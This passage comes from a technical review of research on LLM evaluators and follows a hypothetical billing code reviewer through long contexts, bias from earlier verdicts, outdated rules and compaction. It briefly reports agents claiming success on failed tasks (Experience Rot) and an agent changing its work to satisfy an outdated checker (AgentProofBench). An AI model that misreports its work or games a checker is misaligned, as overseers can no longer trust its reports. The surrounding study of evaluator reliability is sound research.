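Under the formula, enough neutral text can still draw attention away from the evidence. With a million irrelevant tokens in the example above, the evidence would keep about 2% of the attention. Real models may separate evidence from filler much better than these made-up scores do, but we can't tell from a result at 32,000 tokens what happens at a million.

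An evaluator must find the rule and evidence that apply and then reason about them, and these experiments measure both abilities. The billing reviewer's context is also very different from neutral text. By change 180, it holds 179 other changes in the same format, many of them to the same files, and two versions of the retry rule (a later section covers whether evaluators keep using the old one). Even if length were harmless, this material would make the session hard to judge from, and removing contradictions and duplicates would matter more than reducing the token count.

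### Judging a run in pieces

A team can avoid the question by never giving the evaluator a long input. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, describe a system that does this for agent runs. They work for Deepchecks, the company whose framework they are testing.

The system uses the structure that logging software already records, which divides a run into *spans*. Each span is one unit of activity, such as a call to a model or a tool. The judge scores each span separately, sometimes with a little context from neighboring spans. It gives scores from 1 to 5 on questions such as whether the output followed instructions or whether a tool call achieved its purpose. By default, one failed span fails the whole run. Separate checks cover the run as a whole, such as whether the agent kept to its plan or repeated the same call needlessly.

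Madvil and colleagues compared this span-by-span system with giving the whole run to one judge, using GPT-5.4 for both on the *TRAIL* runs. The share of reported errors that fell on a span where people had also marked an error rose from 29.2% with the single judge to 82.3% with the span-by-span system on the GAIA runs, and from 7.0% to 86.0% on the SWE-bench runs. For the recent models they tried as single-pass judges, 22% to 29% of the SWE-bench runs didn't fit in the context window. The span-by-span system handled every run.

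The gain in locating errors is large, but it overstates how much the verdicts improved. The single-pass judge already recognized the kinds of error in a run fairly well, scoring 0.504 on SWE-bench, and splitting the run raised this to 0.698. The single-pass judge mostly failed at matching each error to the right span. A judge that sees one span at a time avoids this problem because the software records which span it sent. Part of the improvement may therefore come from that record rather than from better judgment. The location measure also ignores errors that the evaluator never reports, so an evaluator that flagged only one obvious error per run could score 100%.

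The human labels are also inconsistent. In one run, an agent made the same malformed tool call several times. The annotators assigned the error to the tool's span in two steps and to the model's span in the next two. Splitting also changes the prompts, the scoring questions and the number of calls, so its success doesn't show that the single judge did worse because of length.

Splitting also hides problems that are visible only across spans. Madvil and colleagues give the example of an agent that had to find two figures in a video and invented them. The checks on single spans caught the invention and a malformed tool call, but missed that the agent had never retrieved anything relevant and kept repeating actions that had already failed. The top-down checks caught both of those problems but missed the malformed call. In the billing project, the two harmless-looking changes that together charge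 a customer twice would each pass a single-span check.

False alarms add up too. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 1% of sound spans, independently of one another, and a run fails if any span does. A sound run of 121 spans would then pass only about 30% of the time. The evaluator would reject most sound runs of that length even though its error rate on each span had not risen. The framework allows gentler rules, such as failing a run only when a certain share of its spans fail, but Madvil and colleagues say they still lack a good way to tell a trivial fault from one that matters.

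Deng and colleagues give their judge one segment of the run in full, summaries of all the others, and a map of which steps used the results of earlier ones. Without the division into segments, the share of decisive errors the judge located exactly fell from 52.7% to 44.6%. Without the map it fell to 42.4%, so the map helped about as much as the segments did. The summaries can still omit something important, and on the longest runs the method found only 17.2% of the errors.

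### Testing length and content separately

None of these studies separates length from content in a frontier evaluator, but their methods can be combined into an experiment that would. It would use several hundred short cases with known correct verdicts, such as code changes with and without a planted fault. Each case would contain all the evidence needed to judge it. The evaluator would judge every case in a short version and in longer ones of, say, 30,000, 150,000 and 600,000 tokens. The case, the instructions and the position of the evidence would stay the same.

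The test would add three kinds of text at each length. The first would be neutral prose, left visible, to measure the effect of length alone. The second would be real project history that contains nothing relevant to the case. This history must leave out the evaluator's own past verdicts, since those may bias it separately. The third would be competing material, such as similar changes with different outcomes, or an old rule next to a dated notice that replaces it. The date keeps the case answerable, which Liu's conflicting codes were not.

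Tang and colleagues already make training data in a similar way. They pick out the parts of a document that a verdict depends on, have a strong model judge from those alone, and put the rest of the document back around them.

Because every case appears in every version, the comparison would need far fewer cases than one between different sets of cases. If about a tenth of verdicts changed between two versions, roughly 300 cases would usually be enough to detect a five-point drop. The experimenters would count missing or malformed verdicts separately from wrong ones and report sensitivity and specificity instead of one accuracy figure.

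If accuracy fell with neutral prose, that would mean length does harm by itself. If it fell only with the competing material, the billing team could keep its long record and focus on removing or marking what no longer applies. In that case, a shorter summary that kept both retry rules but omitted their dates would be no safer than the full record.

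## Do earlier verdicts and conversations bias the next verdict?

By change 180, the billing reviewer's context also holds 179 of its own verdicts, most of them approvals. These may affect the verdict on change 180, even though they are weak evidence about it. In experiments, earlier verdicts shifted the next one for most models. The direction of the shift is less clear than the main study suggests, and the experiments used short, artificial sessions.

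### Five earlier verdicts or fifty

For the *AMEL* study ("accumulated message effects on LLM judgments"), Temkit wrote 63 test items and gave them to 12 models. A third of the items were pieces of code, each with the question "Is this code production-ready?" The rest asked whether a forum comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. Each model judged each item ten times in a fresh context and ten times after each of several scripted histories. A history had 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions, with answers that were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. The experiment produced 84,088 responses.

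The reported shift averaged 5.4 percentage points. It was 4.1 points on items where a model had always given the same answer in a fresh context, and 13.5 points on the items the model was least sure of. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 shifted by about 4 points, and the much smaller GPT-4.1 Nano by 12.

Fifty earlier turns had about the same effect as five. Temkit didn't test fewer than five, so the full shift may happen after a single turn. The one exception was Llama 3.2 3B, which kept shifting between 5 and 50 turns in a follow-up that measured the probabilities two models gave to "yes".

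### Which way the verdicts moved

Temkit's numbers show the opposite of its conclusions that models conform to the history and that histories mostly push them toward "no". Its score is the change in the share of answers that match the history's majority, so a positive score means conforming. For an evenly split history, the score is the change in the share of "no" answers. The last column below converts each score into a change in the share of "yes" answers.

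| Earlier answers | Score counts | Reported score (points) | Change in "yes" answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% "no" | "no" answers | −11.3 | +11.3 |
| Evenly split | "no" answers | −10.1 | +10.1 |
| 90% "yes" | "yes" answers | +5.3 | +5.3 |

The models answered "yes" more often after every kind of history than in a fresh context, and most often after a run of "no" answers. Temkit's examples fit this reading. In a fresh context, GPT-4.1 Nano called the comment "This is the dumbest idea I've ever heard. Who approved this?" inappropriate ten times out of ten, but after ten mostly negative judgments it called the comment appropriate ten times out of ten. On the code items, the two models in the follow-up gave "yes" a probability of only 13% and 14% in a fresh context, and every history raised it. The probability of "no" could have risen by at most 14 points. The paper reports shifts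 of 36 to 39 points for these models on code, which are too large to be shifts toward "no".

A general lean toward "yes" also explains a result that Temkit has revised. Temkit first wrote, in the summary published with the code, that models follow the history whatever the right answer is. The later paper reports that they conform when the history agrees with the right answer and resist when it doesn't. If models simply approve more often, they will seem to conform when a good item follows a "yes" history and to resist when it follows a "no" history. Verdicts on clearly bad items hardly changed.

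The 5.4-point average would mean about 54 changed verdicts per 1,000 if all the changes went the same way, but it combines positive and negative scores, which partly cancel. Measured as "yes" answers, the three rows average 8.9 points, or about 89 extra approvals per 1,000. Temkit also found that a model's majority answer flipped, in either direction, in 15.3% of comparisons (about 153 per 1,000) and in 29.3% of those on code. Temkit wrote a third of the items to be borderline, so a batch of clearer work would probably produce fewer flips.

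The corrected direction weakens Temkit's advice to balance expected passes and fails, because an evenly split history shifted verdicts almost as much as a mostly negative one. In a smaller test, three models judged 21 items in a row, so their own earlier verdicts became the history. Their answers differed from those they gave in a fresh context by 11.6 points on average when good and bad items alternated, and by 1.5 points when the good ones came first. Temkit also reports that five mostly negative turns have their full effect wherever they appear among 45 balanced ones. But balanced histories alone shifted the same two models by 30 and 45 points, so the five mostly negative turns may have added nothing.

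The shift comes mainly from earlier judgments, not from earlier text in general. When Temkit replaced the judgments with 50 general-knowledge questions and answers, the two models shifted by only 5 and 18 points.

The study also doesn't show whether the shift makes verdicts worse, because Temkit measured the change from the fresh verdict, not accuracy. A third of the code items were meant to be clearly good, yet GPT-4.1 Nano rejected nearly all the code in a fresh context. The scripted histories contained correct verdicts, including approvals of good code, and may have led the model to apply a more reasonable standard.

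The study has other weaknesses. One person wrote all the items. Five outside annotators barely agreed on which code items were good, bad or borderline. Their agreement was 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.69 for meals. Temkit also dropped the 7% of responses that gave no clear yes or no, including 22% of Opus 4.6's responses. The effect size, which is the average shift divided by its standard deviation, is 0.17. It would fall to 0.03 if all the missing answers went against the effect and rise to 0.32 if they all supported it. Neither extreme is likely, but the missing answers leave the size of the effect uncertain.

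### The verdict just before, and an old verdict on the same work

*Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) found a similar contrast when the earlier verdicts were the models' own. Three models each accepted or rejected the same 30 research proposals in 200 batches, with the order shuffled each time. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals right after a rejection and 66.6% right after an acceptance. The other two models showed a similar pattern.

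Part of that 6.4-point gap comes from using a fixed set of proposals. Each batch contains the same 30, so after the model accepts a good one, fewer good ones remain among the other 29. Even if the model always gave each proposal the same verdict, this would create a gap of 1 in 29, or 3.4 points. The contrast effect could therefore be as small as three points.

An earlier verdict on the *same* piece of work has the opposite effect. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to score 20 texts from 0 to 5. In some requests they added that the text was a revision and had previously received a certain score, which they had picked at random from below 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when told this. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores dropped the most, by 0.7 points. On code, the average drop was less than 0.05 points.

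They also tested GPT-4.1 on business messages with human labels, so this experiment does measure accuracy. On 222 messages that another model had misclassified, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% when it didn't see the old label and 11.3% when it did. On 219 others, showing it a wrong label lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With an instruction to ignore earlier labels, its accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the wrong label was shown. When the model gave numerical scores, neither a similar warning nor step-by-step reasoning helped.

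The billing team faces this problem whenever a rejected change comes back revised. The reviewer can check whether the old objections still hold without being told the old verdict. (None of these experiments had anyone arguing with the model. Verdicts that flip when challenged are a separate problem, covered later.)

### Many criteria in one call

An evaluator can also give many verdicts in a single reply. Developers often grade an answer against a list of criteria, and sending the whole list at once is cheaper than making a separate call for each criterion. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on answers to medical and scientific questions, with Qwen2.5-3B and the larger GPT-OSS-20B as judges.

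The judges were less accurate with the whole list in seven of eight comparisons. The smaller judge became more lenient, which raised its sensitivity and lowered its specificity, and its explanations supported its verdicts less often. The larger judge changed much less. The "correct" labels came from a majority vote of three stronger models, so accuracy here means agreement with those models, not with people.

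The smaller judge was more lenient from the first criteria onward, and the increase in leniency was smallest near the end. If each verdict biased the next, the leniency should have built up along the list, so this probably isn't the effect that Temkit studied. A more likely cause is that a small model has trouble applying a whole list at once. For a small judge, one call per criterion is worth considering, even when every answer already gets a fresh context.

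### Should a reviewer share the author's session?

The billing reviewer was checking code it hadn't written, but many people ask a model to check its own work in the conversation that produced it. Song's Cross-Context Review moves that check to a new session. To test the method, Song had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed each piece three times under each of four conditions.

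Song scores each review by F1, which combines two measures. *Precision*, $P$, is the share of the reviewer's findings that match a planted error. *Recall*, $R$, is the share of planted errors that it finds. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

which is high only if both are high. A typical review in a fresh session made 4.5 findings, of which 1.4 matched one of the five planted errors. That gives a precision of 31%, a recall of 28% and an F1 of about 29%.

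The table gives the average F1 in each run, in percent.

| Review condition | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, work only | 37.2 | 25.0 | 23.7 | 28.6 |
| Author's session, first review | 25.7 | 28.6 | excluded | 27.1 |
| Fresh session, with the original request | 23.8 | 20.8 | 26.9 | 23.8 |
| Author's session, second review | 18.7 | 22.5 | 23.9 | 21.7 |

The first version of the paper tested only run 1 for significance and wrongly stated that the fresh session came first in all three runs, when it did so only in run 1. While rechecking the records, Song also found that 92% of the finding descriptions in one run of self-reviews appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Song excluded that run because the descriptions might not have been real model output.

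Without it, the fresh session leads a single self-review by 1.5 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.26), though the lead would be significant with it included (p = 0.043). Both kinds of review found 1.4 of the five planted errors on average. The fresh session's lead came from making about one fewer unmatched finding per piece, and some unmatched findings may have been real errors that Song hadn't planted.

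The fresh session's lead over a second review in the author's session remained statistically significant (p = 0.004), although the two were level in run 3. Even this comparison is confounded by language, because the fresh sessions wrote their reviews in English and the others in Korean, and the matching program compared both with Korean descriptions of the errors.

In the October 2026 paper, Song again reports 28.6% against 27.1%. These figures come from the same records, so they don't count as a second test. The paper adds reviewers from other developers. One fresh review by Claude and one by another model together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

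A fresh session also doesn't protect a reviewer from claims that the author wrote into the work. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested agents that review code. In one task, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the author's description both stated what it was supposed to do. Only a few failures were of this kind. Many others came from missing information, because the fault depended on the rest of the code or on how an outside library behaved. Hiding the author's explanations might prevent the first kind of failure, but showing the reviewer only the change would make the second more common.

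### Testing a real review session

There is still a good case for judging each unrelated item in a fresh context. The model may lose its sense of the standard, but a few fixed examples in the prompt can provide one. The case is much weaker for connected work like the billing project, because no experiment here shows that a long review session makes verdicts less accurate.

Long sessions may also do harm that these experiments couldn't detect. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) followed a coding agent, not an evaluator, as it rebuilt an existing program. After about eight hours, the agent spent 52 of its next 55 checks on syntax highlighting, which accounted for one of 173 failing tests. Two fresh sessions that started from the same code compared 37 and 22 features in their first hour, while the old session compared six. This was a single run, and on two other tasks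 the long session kept making progress. But a reviewer that narrowed its checks this way would miss faults without becoming more lenient.

A team could test whether earlier verdicts and conversations bias the next verdict by copying a real review session at several points, such as changes 20, 100 and 200, and having reviewers judge the same new changes. One copy would keep the full history. A second would keep the earlier changes and test results, but without the verdicts or the explanations that reveal them. A third reviewer would start fresh with the current rules and access to the code. Some of the new changes would be sound, some would contain a planted fault, and some would be faulty only in combination with an earlier change. The team would also record which files and tests each reviewer checked.

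If about 15% of verdicts differed between two copies, as in Temkit's data, the team would need roughly 470 faulty changes to detect a five-point difference in specificity, and roughly 470 sound changes to detect the same difference in sensitivity. If the copy without verdicts did better than the one with the full history, the team could remove old verdicts and keep the rest of the session. If the fresh reviewer caught as many of the combined faults as the other two, the long session would have no remaining advantage.

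## Do evaluators keep using facts that are out of date?

After the team lead bans automatic retries, the billing reviewer could still approve one for three reasons, each of which needs a different remedy. The reviewer may never have received the notice. It may have the notice in its context but still apply the old rule. Or it may apply the new rule but fail to infer that it also covers, for example, a nightly job that charges failed cards again.

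Language models make all three mistakes in experiments, some of them most of the time. But most of these experiments tested assistants and agents, and the experiment that came closest to testing evaluators found a much smaller effect.

### The update never arrives

An evaluator can miss an update because nobody sent it, a summary left it out, or it sits in a file the evaluator doesn't open. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested judges that lacked the material the judged system had to respect. The system revised its work in response to their reports, and on two of three datasets it ended up worse than it had started. A more capable judge didn't make up for the missing material.

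*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) studied what happens when agents making business decisions don't open the file that would show a note is out of date. Each agent inherited six short notes, one of which prohibited a targeted discount. A newer record had withdrawn the prohibition, and an agent that checked the note's source would see it, but each agent could check only two notes before deciding.

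In the main run, six models followed the outdated prohibition in 116 of 150 cases. In all 32 cases where the agent checked the note containing the prohibition, it saw the correction and followed the newer record. In the other 118 cases, the agent made the up-to-date choice only twice. Agents checked the note about one time in five, compared with two times in three when it contained no prohibition. The experiment doesn't show why the prohibition reduced checking.

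Showing the date of the latest source record beside each note didn't clearly help. It did help to give agents a one-sentence rule to prefer checking notes that state a limit on one of the options they are considering. In a version with three such notes, this rule raised correct decisions from 16 of 150 to all 150. A rule to check the oldest notes made no difference.

The perfect score is partly due to the easy setting. An agent that picked two of the three limiting notes at random would find the outdated one two times in three, and that note also blocked the most tempting option. A reviewer with a hundred old rules would find it harder to choose which ones to check. Still, the billing reviewer could follow a similar policy by opening the current version of any rule that decides whether a change passes.

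### The old value wins

A model can also answer from an older version of a fact even when the update is in its context. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this *stale binding*, which means the model returns an old value of the right variable. The study tested question-answering models, not evaluators.

In the simplest test, a variable is given several values in turn, with unrelated lines in between, and the model has to give the current one. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was almost always right when the value never changed. In a 20-line list, its accuracy was 91% with two old values and 51% with eight. In an 80-line list with eight old values, it was 38%. Of 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right variable.

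Stronger models stay accurate through more updates. GPT-4o answered correctly in 43 of 50 cases with 64 old values. In a separate test with 256 old values, it returned an old value in 32 of 36 cases, even when it reasoned briefly first. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reason at greater length, answered all 36 correctly.

Guo and colleagues then built a test that newer models fail. Each log has 2,048 operations, many of which move items among 16 slots, and the model must say which item is in a given slot at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. Nine of Opus's failures were responses that hit the output limit. Both models answered all 40 correctly when they received the resolved state, a list of each slot's final contents.

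These low scores are weak evidence of whether a reviewer would apply an old rule. The current answer never appears in the log, so the model has to work it out by tracing hundreds of moves. In one failure, Opus traced 210 moves correctly and then went to the wrong slot, which is a calculation error. Because the same 16 items keep circulating, almost any wrong answer will be an item the slot once held. The result does show that software should supply the current state if it can. In four pilot cases that Sol had failed, it answered correctly once the log included an accurate checkpoint before the last 512 operations.

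Another of their tests is closer to reviewing. Four reasoning models had to book venues or schedule sessions after the budget, capacity and other requirements had changed, sometimes several times. They chose the best option in 88 to 95 of 96 cases. The other responses were malformed, cut off or missing, and no readable answer relied on an outdated requirement. The prompts stated which instruction took precedence, so a strong reviewer would probably apply the retry ban if the notice plainly replaced the old rule.

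### Why more old values make it worse

A model that returns an old value may have lost the current one, or it may still have it and fail to use it. To test this, Guo and colleagues trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations just before it answers, to pick the current value from 21 candidates. When the model gave an old value, the probe assigned the current one an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2% in Llama-3.1-8B. With randomly shuffled labels, the probability was 3.2% to 6.4%. The current value was therefore still readable inside both models when they answered wrongly, but this doesn't prove that the models were using it, since the probe is a separate classifier.

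The attention formula from the section on input length also shows how a value can be available and still lose. Suppose, as a simplification, that a single layer copies one value from the context, with a chance equal to that value's share of the attention. If the current value's score is higher than that of each of $k$ old values by a gap $g$, and the temperature is 1 (which leaves the scores unscaled), the chance of choosing the current value is

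$$P(\text{current}) = \frac{1}{1 + k e^{-g}}$$

With a gap of 2, $e^{-g}$ is about 0.135, and the probability of selecting the current value is 0.88 with one old value, 0.48 with eight and 0.10 with 64. The probability falls because there are more old values, even though the current value's score stays the same. Keeping it at 0.9 would require a gap of $\ln(9k)$ for $k$ old values, which is 2.2 for one and 6.4 for 64. Neutral filler doesn't affect the odds between current and old values, because it reduces attention to both by the same proportion.

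The formula explains the direction of the effect better than its size. Qwen's 91% accuracy with two old values implies a gap of about 3. At that gap, the formula predicts 72% accuracy with eight old values, but Qwen scored 51%. The errors also weren't spread evenly across the old values. With eight old values, the most recent accounted for 44% of old-value errors, compared with 12.5% under an even split.

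The billing project has only one old retry rule, but by change 131 the reviewer may have quoted it in many approvals. If each of 20 mentions competed like a separate old value, $k$ would be 20 instead of 1, and the probability at a gap of 2 would fall to 0.27. Guo and colleagues didn't test such repeated quotations, but they found that a single reminder of an old value can matter. When a dialogue mentioned an old preference shortly before the question, and said that it was no longer current, Qwen2.5-7B gave an old answer 36.7% of the time, compared with 14.8% when the same mention came earlier. GPT-4o gave no old answers in either case.

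The researchers could correct many errors by shifting attention toward the current value inside the model. This requires access to the model's internals and a program that can already identify the current value. A team with such a program can instead state the current value just before the question. In the researchers' tests, doing so raised accuracy in all seven small open models, for example from 37.6% to 88.0% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 41.7% to 65.4% in Llama-3.1-8B.

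### Misleading dates and old habits

Dates can mislead a model about which of two rules is current. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters a current value from an authoritative source and a note containing an outdated one. The largest model always ignored the note when it was plain, but always followed it at the strongest setting, where the note looked newer than the authoritative value. The smallest model followed the plain note in 19% of cases and the note at the strongest setting in 63%.

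Preferring the item with the later date is usually sensible, but here the date was misleading. The same thing can happen when nobody intends to mislead. If the billing summary from change 180 repeats the old retry rule, that rule will appear newer than the notice from change 120. Records should therefore give the date each rule took effect as well as the date it was recorded.

In a comparison of remedies, labeling each item with its source and time raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 41% to 95%, but the smallest model reached only 79%. Deleting the outdated item brought every model to at least 95%.

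Agents can also act out of habit even when they have updated information. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had agents use a calendar, a task list and a mail service whose interfaces then changed without warning. In one case, an agent scheduled a meeting and listed the participants under "attendees". The service then renamed that field "guests". The tool definition in the next request listed "guests", but the agent wrote "attendees" again. The service accepted the call and stored a meeting with no participants.

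With complete documentation available, agents without earlier experience succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks. Agents with out-of-date experience succeeded in 49% when the tool definition they were given showed the change, and in as few as 26% when they had to look it up. At most 6% of experienced agents searched the documentation before acting. In 347 of 348 failed runs, the agent reported that the task was done. Success fell with more experience, from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten.

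The effect of the remedies depended heavily on where the researchers put them. A notice that the service had been updated, with version numbers, raised success only from 46% to 50%, though it didn't say what had changed. An instruction to check the documentation raised success to 99% when it came with the request. The same instruction lowered success to 29% when it was in the system prompt, which holds an agent's standing instructions. Telling agents to read back what they had stored and correct any mismatch raised success to 91%, but took more than twice as many model calls.

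A reviewer would carry out the read-back step by comparing a finished verdict with the current rule. Xu and colleagues also found that agents copied check steps from histories the researchers had written for them, and this copying hid most of the problem. A test of long-running evaluators should therefore let them build up their own history, or they may look safer than they are.

### The consequences go unnoticed

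A new fact can make an old one false without mentioning it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios of this kind for testing personal assistants. In one, a user who cycles to work later mentions breaking a leg. Both statements appear in a chat history of up to 150,000 tokens, and the assistant gets three separate questions per scenario, 1,200 in total. One is a direct question about whether the old fact still holds. Another takes the old fact for granted, such as a request for a bicycle maintenance plan because the user rides every day. The third depends on the new fact without mentioning it, such as a request for a commuting plan for the week.

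Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 55.2% overall. The table gives its accuracy in percent. In some scenarios, the new statement is about the same fact as the old one, as when a user who lives in Seattle sets up utilities in a new apartment in Portland. In others, it is about a different fact that affects the old one, like the broken leg.

| Question | Same fact changed | Related fact changed |
|---|---|---|
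| Asks whether the old fact still holds | 92 | 69 |
| Takes the old fact for granted | 30 | 14 |
| Depends on the new fact | 71 | 55 |

Gemini usually recognized that a fact was out of date when asked about it, but accepted the same fact when the request assumed it. Code reviewers often get requests that assume facts. If a developer writes "this adds the standard three retries" and asks whether the loop is correct, the reviewer may check the loop without questioning whether three is still the standard. The team could instead ask which rule governs the change and whether it still applies, which is closer to the question Gemini answered well.

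Some of the scenarios are debatable. In one, a scorpion in the user's boot is supposed to show that the user has left Portland, but the user might only be travelling. Experts reviewed every scenario, but a model that doesn't readily draw that conclusion isn't clearly wrong, so the scores in the right-hand column may be somewhat too harsh.

Retrieving the new statement wasn't enough either. LightMem, a memory system that stores and retrieves parts of a conversation, retrieved the new statement for 77.5% of the questions that took the old fact for granted, but it still failed 99% of the questions for which it did so. Chao and colleagues built a system called CUPMEM. When new information arrives, CUPMEM looks for stored facts that may no longer hold and marks them as outdated. With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, this raised overall accuracy from 8.7% to 68.0%. But CUPMEM scored only 32%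 and 43% on requests that depended on the new fact without mentioning it, so marking old facts as outdated doesn't ensure that the model acts on the new ones.

Similarly, when the billing team posts the ban, it could search for every approval that relied on the old rule and reopen those changes. Otherwise the new rule would apply to change 131, but an unsafe retry approved at change 60 would stay in the software.

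### Evaluators whose requirements change

*AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on evaluators. Two DeepSeek models, Flash and Pro, wrote programs that check whether a web agent has completed a task. Each program compares the application's data before and after the agent's work. The researchers then kept the program and the instruction the same, but changed the starting data so that a different result was correct.

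One instruction told the agent to assign a garden plot to someone and keep the plot's initial status. The status was "Active" when the model wrote its program and "Dormant" in the changed version. One of Pro's programs hard-coded "Active", so it rejected correct work that left the plot dormant and accepted work that wrongly made it active. Pro's other program for the task read the starting status each time and judged every outcome correctly.

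Most programs handled the change. For each of 48 tasks, each model wrote two programs for the original data and two for the changed data, making 96 programs per model for each version of the data. The table shows how many of each 96 judged every outcome in the main test correctly.

| Model | Original data | Reused on changed data | Rewritten for changed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 89 | 83 | 85 |
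| DeepSeek Pro | 83 | 81 | 87 |

Reused programs scored 1.6 points lower in balanced accuracy than rewritten ones for Flash and 5.0 points lower for Pro, though both confidence intervals include zero. The prompt told the models to derive requirements from the current data, which probably kept the losses small.

Another test, similar to the mistake at change 131, presented an outcome that was correct under the original requirement but was now wrong. Flash's reused programs accepted it in 6 of 96 cases and Pro's in 5. Rewritten programs also accepted it, in 5 cases for Flash and 2 for Pro, so an outdated requirement explains only some of these errors.

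But a few outdated evaluators can do damage when agents act on their verdicts. In one task, an agent correctly assigned issues to the current team, but the evaluator program rejected the work because it still checked for the old team. The agent then moved two issues to the old team, and the program approved the result. Ning and colleagues used 44 of Pro's programs to decide when an agent's work was finished, with two runs for each. Of the 33 programs that had made no errors on the changed data, 32 led to correct results in both runs, compared with one of the 11 that had made errors.

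These programs are fixed code written by a language model, so testing them can't show what happens as an evaluator's context fills up. The study also tested language models that judged each case from scratch and could look up the current data. Their balanced accuracy on the changed tasks was about 97%, compared with 93% and 90% for the reused programs. The study didn't test a model that had spent weeks judging under the old requirement.

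### Judges that ignore the rule in front of them

An evaluator can also give an outdated verdict even when its context contains only the new rule. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on health conversations with answers from Gemma and LLaMA. It kept each conversation and answer the same but reversed the grading criterion, which should have reversed the verdict. The judge reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for Gemma and 32.2% for LLaMA. Some of the reversed criteria may have been faulty, because a small model wrote them and the researchers checked them by hand only qualitatively. Even so, a team can't assume that rewriting a rule will change the verdicts.

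Outdated facts can also come from a judge's training. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the reference answers that judges used for grading and found that judges tended to favor what they had learned in training over a reference that contradicted it. When the replacement matched what they had learned, they graded almost as accurately as with the original reference. *Task Matters* (2025) found the same tendency in GPT-4o as a judge. GPT-5.2 showed the steepest decline of the models tested when its stored knowledge conflicted with the context, so newer models don't necessarily avoid the problem. An evaluator might therefore mark an answer wrong because it is more current than the evaluator's training. A fresh session wouldn't help, since the old fact isn't in the context.

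The results on agents probably apply in part to judges, because the same models do both jobs. They probably apply least to a strong reasoning model given an explicit notice and clear rules of precedence, since models in that position made almost no errors even as assistants. They probably apply more when the reviewer must infer what a change affects, or when the request assumes the old rule. How often a long-running reviewer makes mistakes in either case is unknown. Meanwhile, the billing team can put the current retry rule, with the date it took effect, next to each payment change it sends for review. In *Experience Rot*, documentation placed with the request led to success in 99% of tasks, compared with about 55% when the same text was in the system prompt or tool description.

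## What does an evaluator lose when its context is compacted?

Putting the current rule next to each payment change works if someone knows which rule applies. When the billing reviewer's context fills up, compaction reduces everything else it has learned by change 180 to a summary, including standing instructions, test results and the reasons for past approvals. In experiments, agents usually finished their tasks after compaction, but the summaries often left out rules about how to do the work, which evaluators depend on heavily.

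### How compaction works

The software around a model counts the tokens after each turn and starts compaction at a set threshold. The threshold is usually 90% to 95% of the context window, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). Inspect, a testing framework, defaults to 90% and can first warn the model to save important content to a memory tool, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Compaction*. Anthropic also lets developers compact at natural boundaries, such as after a certain number of support tickets. A team could use this option to compact only between reviews.

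The software then prompts the model to write a summary. Salle and colleagues used OpenCode, an open-source coding tool. Its prompt lists what the summary should cover: what the model has done, what it is working on, which files it is changing and what comes next. The list also includes important decisions, the reasons for them, and any "constraints, or preferences that should persist".

Finally, the software starts a fresh context. In OpenCode, this contains the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. Some other tools also keep the first message or the latest turns word for word. Whether a rule survives therefore depends partly on where someone wrote it. If the billing team put its original rules in the system prompt, they survive every compaction. The team lead posted the ban on retries as an ordinary message, which survives only if the summary repeats it. The reviewer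 could therefore still see the old limit of three retries but not the ban.

Salle and colleagues compared this default method, self-summarization, with four variants. They tested agents on PaperBench, where agents write code to reproduce machine-learning papers and are scored from 0 to 1. Compaction occurred at 160,000 tokens.

| Variant | What it does | Score compared with self-summarization |
|---|---|---|
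| Clear old tool output | Deletes older results but keeps a record of each call; still summarizes when necessary | About the same for all models |
| Save the history to disk | Writes the full history to a file and puts its location in the summary | About the same for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4; 0.24 instead of 0.38 for GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Delete old reasoning | Removes the model's earlier reasoning before it summarizes | 0.43 instead of 0.59 for GPT-5.4; no clear change for the others |
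| Use a smaller summarizer | Has Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summary | 0.43 instead of 0.59 for GPT-5.4; 0.18 instead of 0.38 for GPT-5.3-Codex; no clear change for Opus 4.6 |

None of the variants did better than the default, not even the saved history, which in principle loses nothing. The saved file helps only if the agent realizes that something is missing and opens it. In Nakayashiki's experiment on outdated notes, agents checked the note that mattered only about one time in five.

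Clearing old tool output from an evaluator's context removes the evidence behind its past verdicts but keeps the verdicts and the rules. Summarizing the context can lose the rules and verdicts as well as the evidence.

### Why agents often cope well

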